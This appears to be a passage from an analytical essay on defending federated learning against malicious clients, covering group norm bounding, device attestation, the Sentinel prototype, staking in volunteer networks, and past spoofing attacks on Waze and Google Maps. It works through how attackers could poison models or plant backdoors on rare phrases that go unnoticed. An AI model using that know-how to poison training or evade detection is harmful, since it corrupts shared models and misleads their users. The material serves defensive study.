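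Suppose a cohort of 5,000 phones is split into 50 groups of 100, and the server limits each group's total to 100 times the threshold τ for one phone. A malicious phone that ignores its own limit can then contribute as much as its whole group is allowed. Limiting groups instead of phones thus multiplies the attacker's influence by up to 100, but it still prevents one phone from destroying the model. The chance that a group contains at least one malicious phone is 1 − (1 − M)¹⁰⁰, where M is the malicious share of phones. This is about 1% when M is 0.01% and 9.5% when M is 0.1%. The server could also take the median of the group totals, which would tolerate 9.5% bad groups. If 10% of phones were malicious, almost every group would contain one, and neither method would help.

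Many operators don't face this problem because they don't hide the updates. Chen and colleagues' table of platforms doesn't list secure aggregation for five of the nine from industry. Servers on those platforms can bound updates directly, but clients get less privacy.

### Phones, cameras and volunteers

An attested phone keyboard comes closest to the deployment that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe. The platform's owner vouches for the hardware, nearly all honest clients can pass the check, and each remaining fake client needs a real phone. Premise 1 is a reasonable approximation there, except when attackers use phone farms.

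A developer who builds a similar app on third-party software starts with much less built-in protection. The table by Chen and colleagues marks eight platforms as suitable for real deployments, and six of them list no security guarantee. The other two, from IBM and Alibaba, offer rules such as Krum. That column covers how platforms combine updates, not how they admit clients, so an empty entry doesn't mean that anyone can join. A developer can add Android's or Apple's attestation to an app whatever training software it uses. Still, the table suggests that developers have to handle security themselves, which fits Mozaffari and colleagues' concern about third-party software.

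Twelve of the 14 platforms offer differential privacy, a method that normally shortens each update and then adds noise. A developer who switches it on may also get norm bounding if the server, rather than the client, shortens the updates.

Whether a deployment of cameras or routers can keep fake clients out depends largely on who installs the devices. Mozaffari and colleagues give the example of traffic cameras that jointly learn to predict congestion. A city that installs 5,000 cameras can give each one a key and refuse all other devices, so an attacker would have to break into a real camera. Consumer routers and TV boxes are different because the operator doesn't know who owns them. Google's attestation covers only devices with its app store. Makers of other Android devices could set up their own attestation, but Google isn't aware of any that have.

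The hardware doesn't have to be expensive. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype called Sentinel on the Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Ordinary phone attestation covers the state of the device and the identity of the app, while Sentinel also monitors the training:

1. The server sends the device the current model and a fresh challenge.
2. A recorder in a protected part of the processor logs the order in which the training program runs its steps and how it uses the data, the settings and the model's parameters.
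3. The device signs the log, the update and the challenge together.
4. The server compares the log with what honest training should produce, and leaves out any update that doesn't match.

This would stop an attacker who has broken into a camera from sending an invented update, and in tests it added little time or memory use. It does much less about false inputs, because the recorder can show that nobody changed the images after training began but not that the camera was looking at a real street. Zhang and colleagues accept that defending against attackers with physical access to the device, including attacks through its sensors, needs further work. They designed Sentinel for military use, and makers of ordinary cameras would have to build in the same protection for it to work there.

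An open network of volunteers has neither a platform owner nor a list of members. It can ask participants for a deposit, or stake, and give them influence in proportion to it. The number of identities then no longer matters, because splitting a deposit among 1,000 fake clients gains nothing. If honest participants have deposited S in total, an attacker who wants a fraction f of the influence needs

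f · S / (1 − f)

To hold 10% of all deposits, an attacker must put in one ninth as much as everyone else combined, which is $1 million if honest deposits total $9 million. The attacker gets the money back unless the network can prove misconduct, which is difficult in federated learning because honest updates vary so much.

An attacker can exploit a reputation system by having fake clients behave well until they have earned trust, then using that trust to attack. Newcomers must also start with little influence, or participants with a bad record will rejoin under new names, as Fung and colleagues described.

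Volunteer networks may have an advantage when the training data are public, because they can give the same task to several participants and compare their answers. The operator of a phone keyboard can't do that, because nobody else has the user's text. The operator of an open network that trains on private data should plan for a large share of participants to be malicious.

### Attacks on real systems

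People have misled crowdsourced services with both fake phones and real ones. In 2016, Gang Wang, Ben Zhao and colleagues showed that software posing as phones could report false congestion to Waze, a navigation app that relies on users' reports, and cause it to reroute drivers. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street.

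Device attestation is meant to prevent the first case. The second resembles the phone farm, since Weckert's phones were real and needed no tampering. Both attacks worked with few devices because hardly any honest reports from the same street contradicted them. The closest equivalent in federated learning is a backdoor on a rare input rather than an attack on a model's overall accuracy.

Evidence about federated learning itself is less direct. Shejwalkar and colleagues, Cao and Gong, and Mozaffari and colleagues all argue from simulations, and the malware attack on Gboard that Mouri and colleagues describe is hypothetical.

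A lack of public reports would not mean much on its own, because a failed or poisoned training run could easily go unreported. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that Google compares each newly trained model with others in live tests before release. A badly damaged model would therefore never reach most users. Engineers might blame the damage on a software fault, and they would struggle to investigate it because the system keeps no record of individual phones' updates. A company that did find an attack would have little reason to announce it.

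Years without a visible failure would be some evidence that attackers haven't forced badly damaged models into use. They would be almost no evidence against a performance drop of 1 or 2 points, which an operator can't distinguish from the limits of the data, or against a backdoor on a phrase nobody thought to test.
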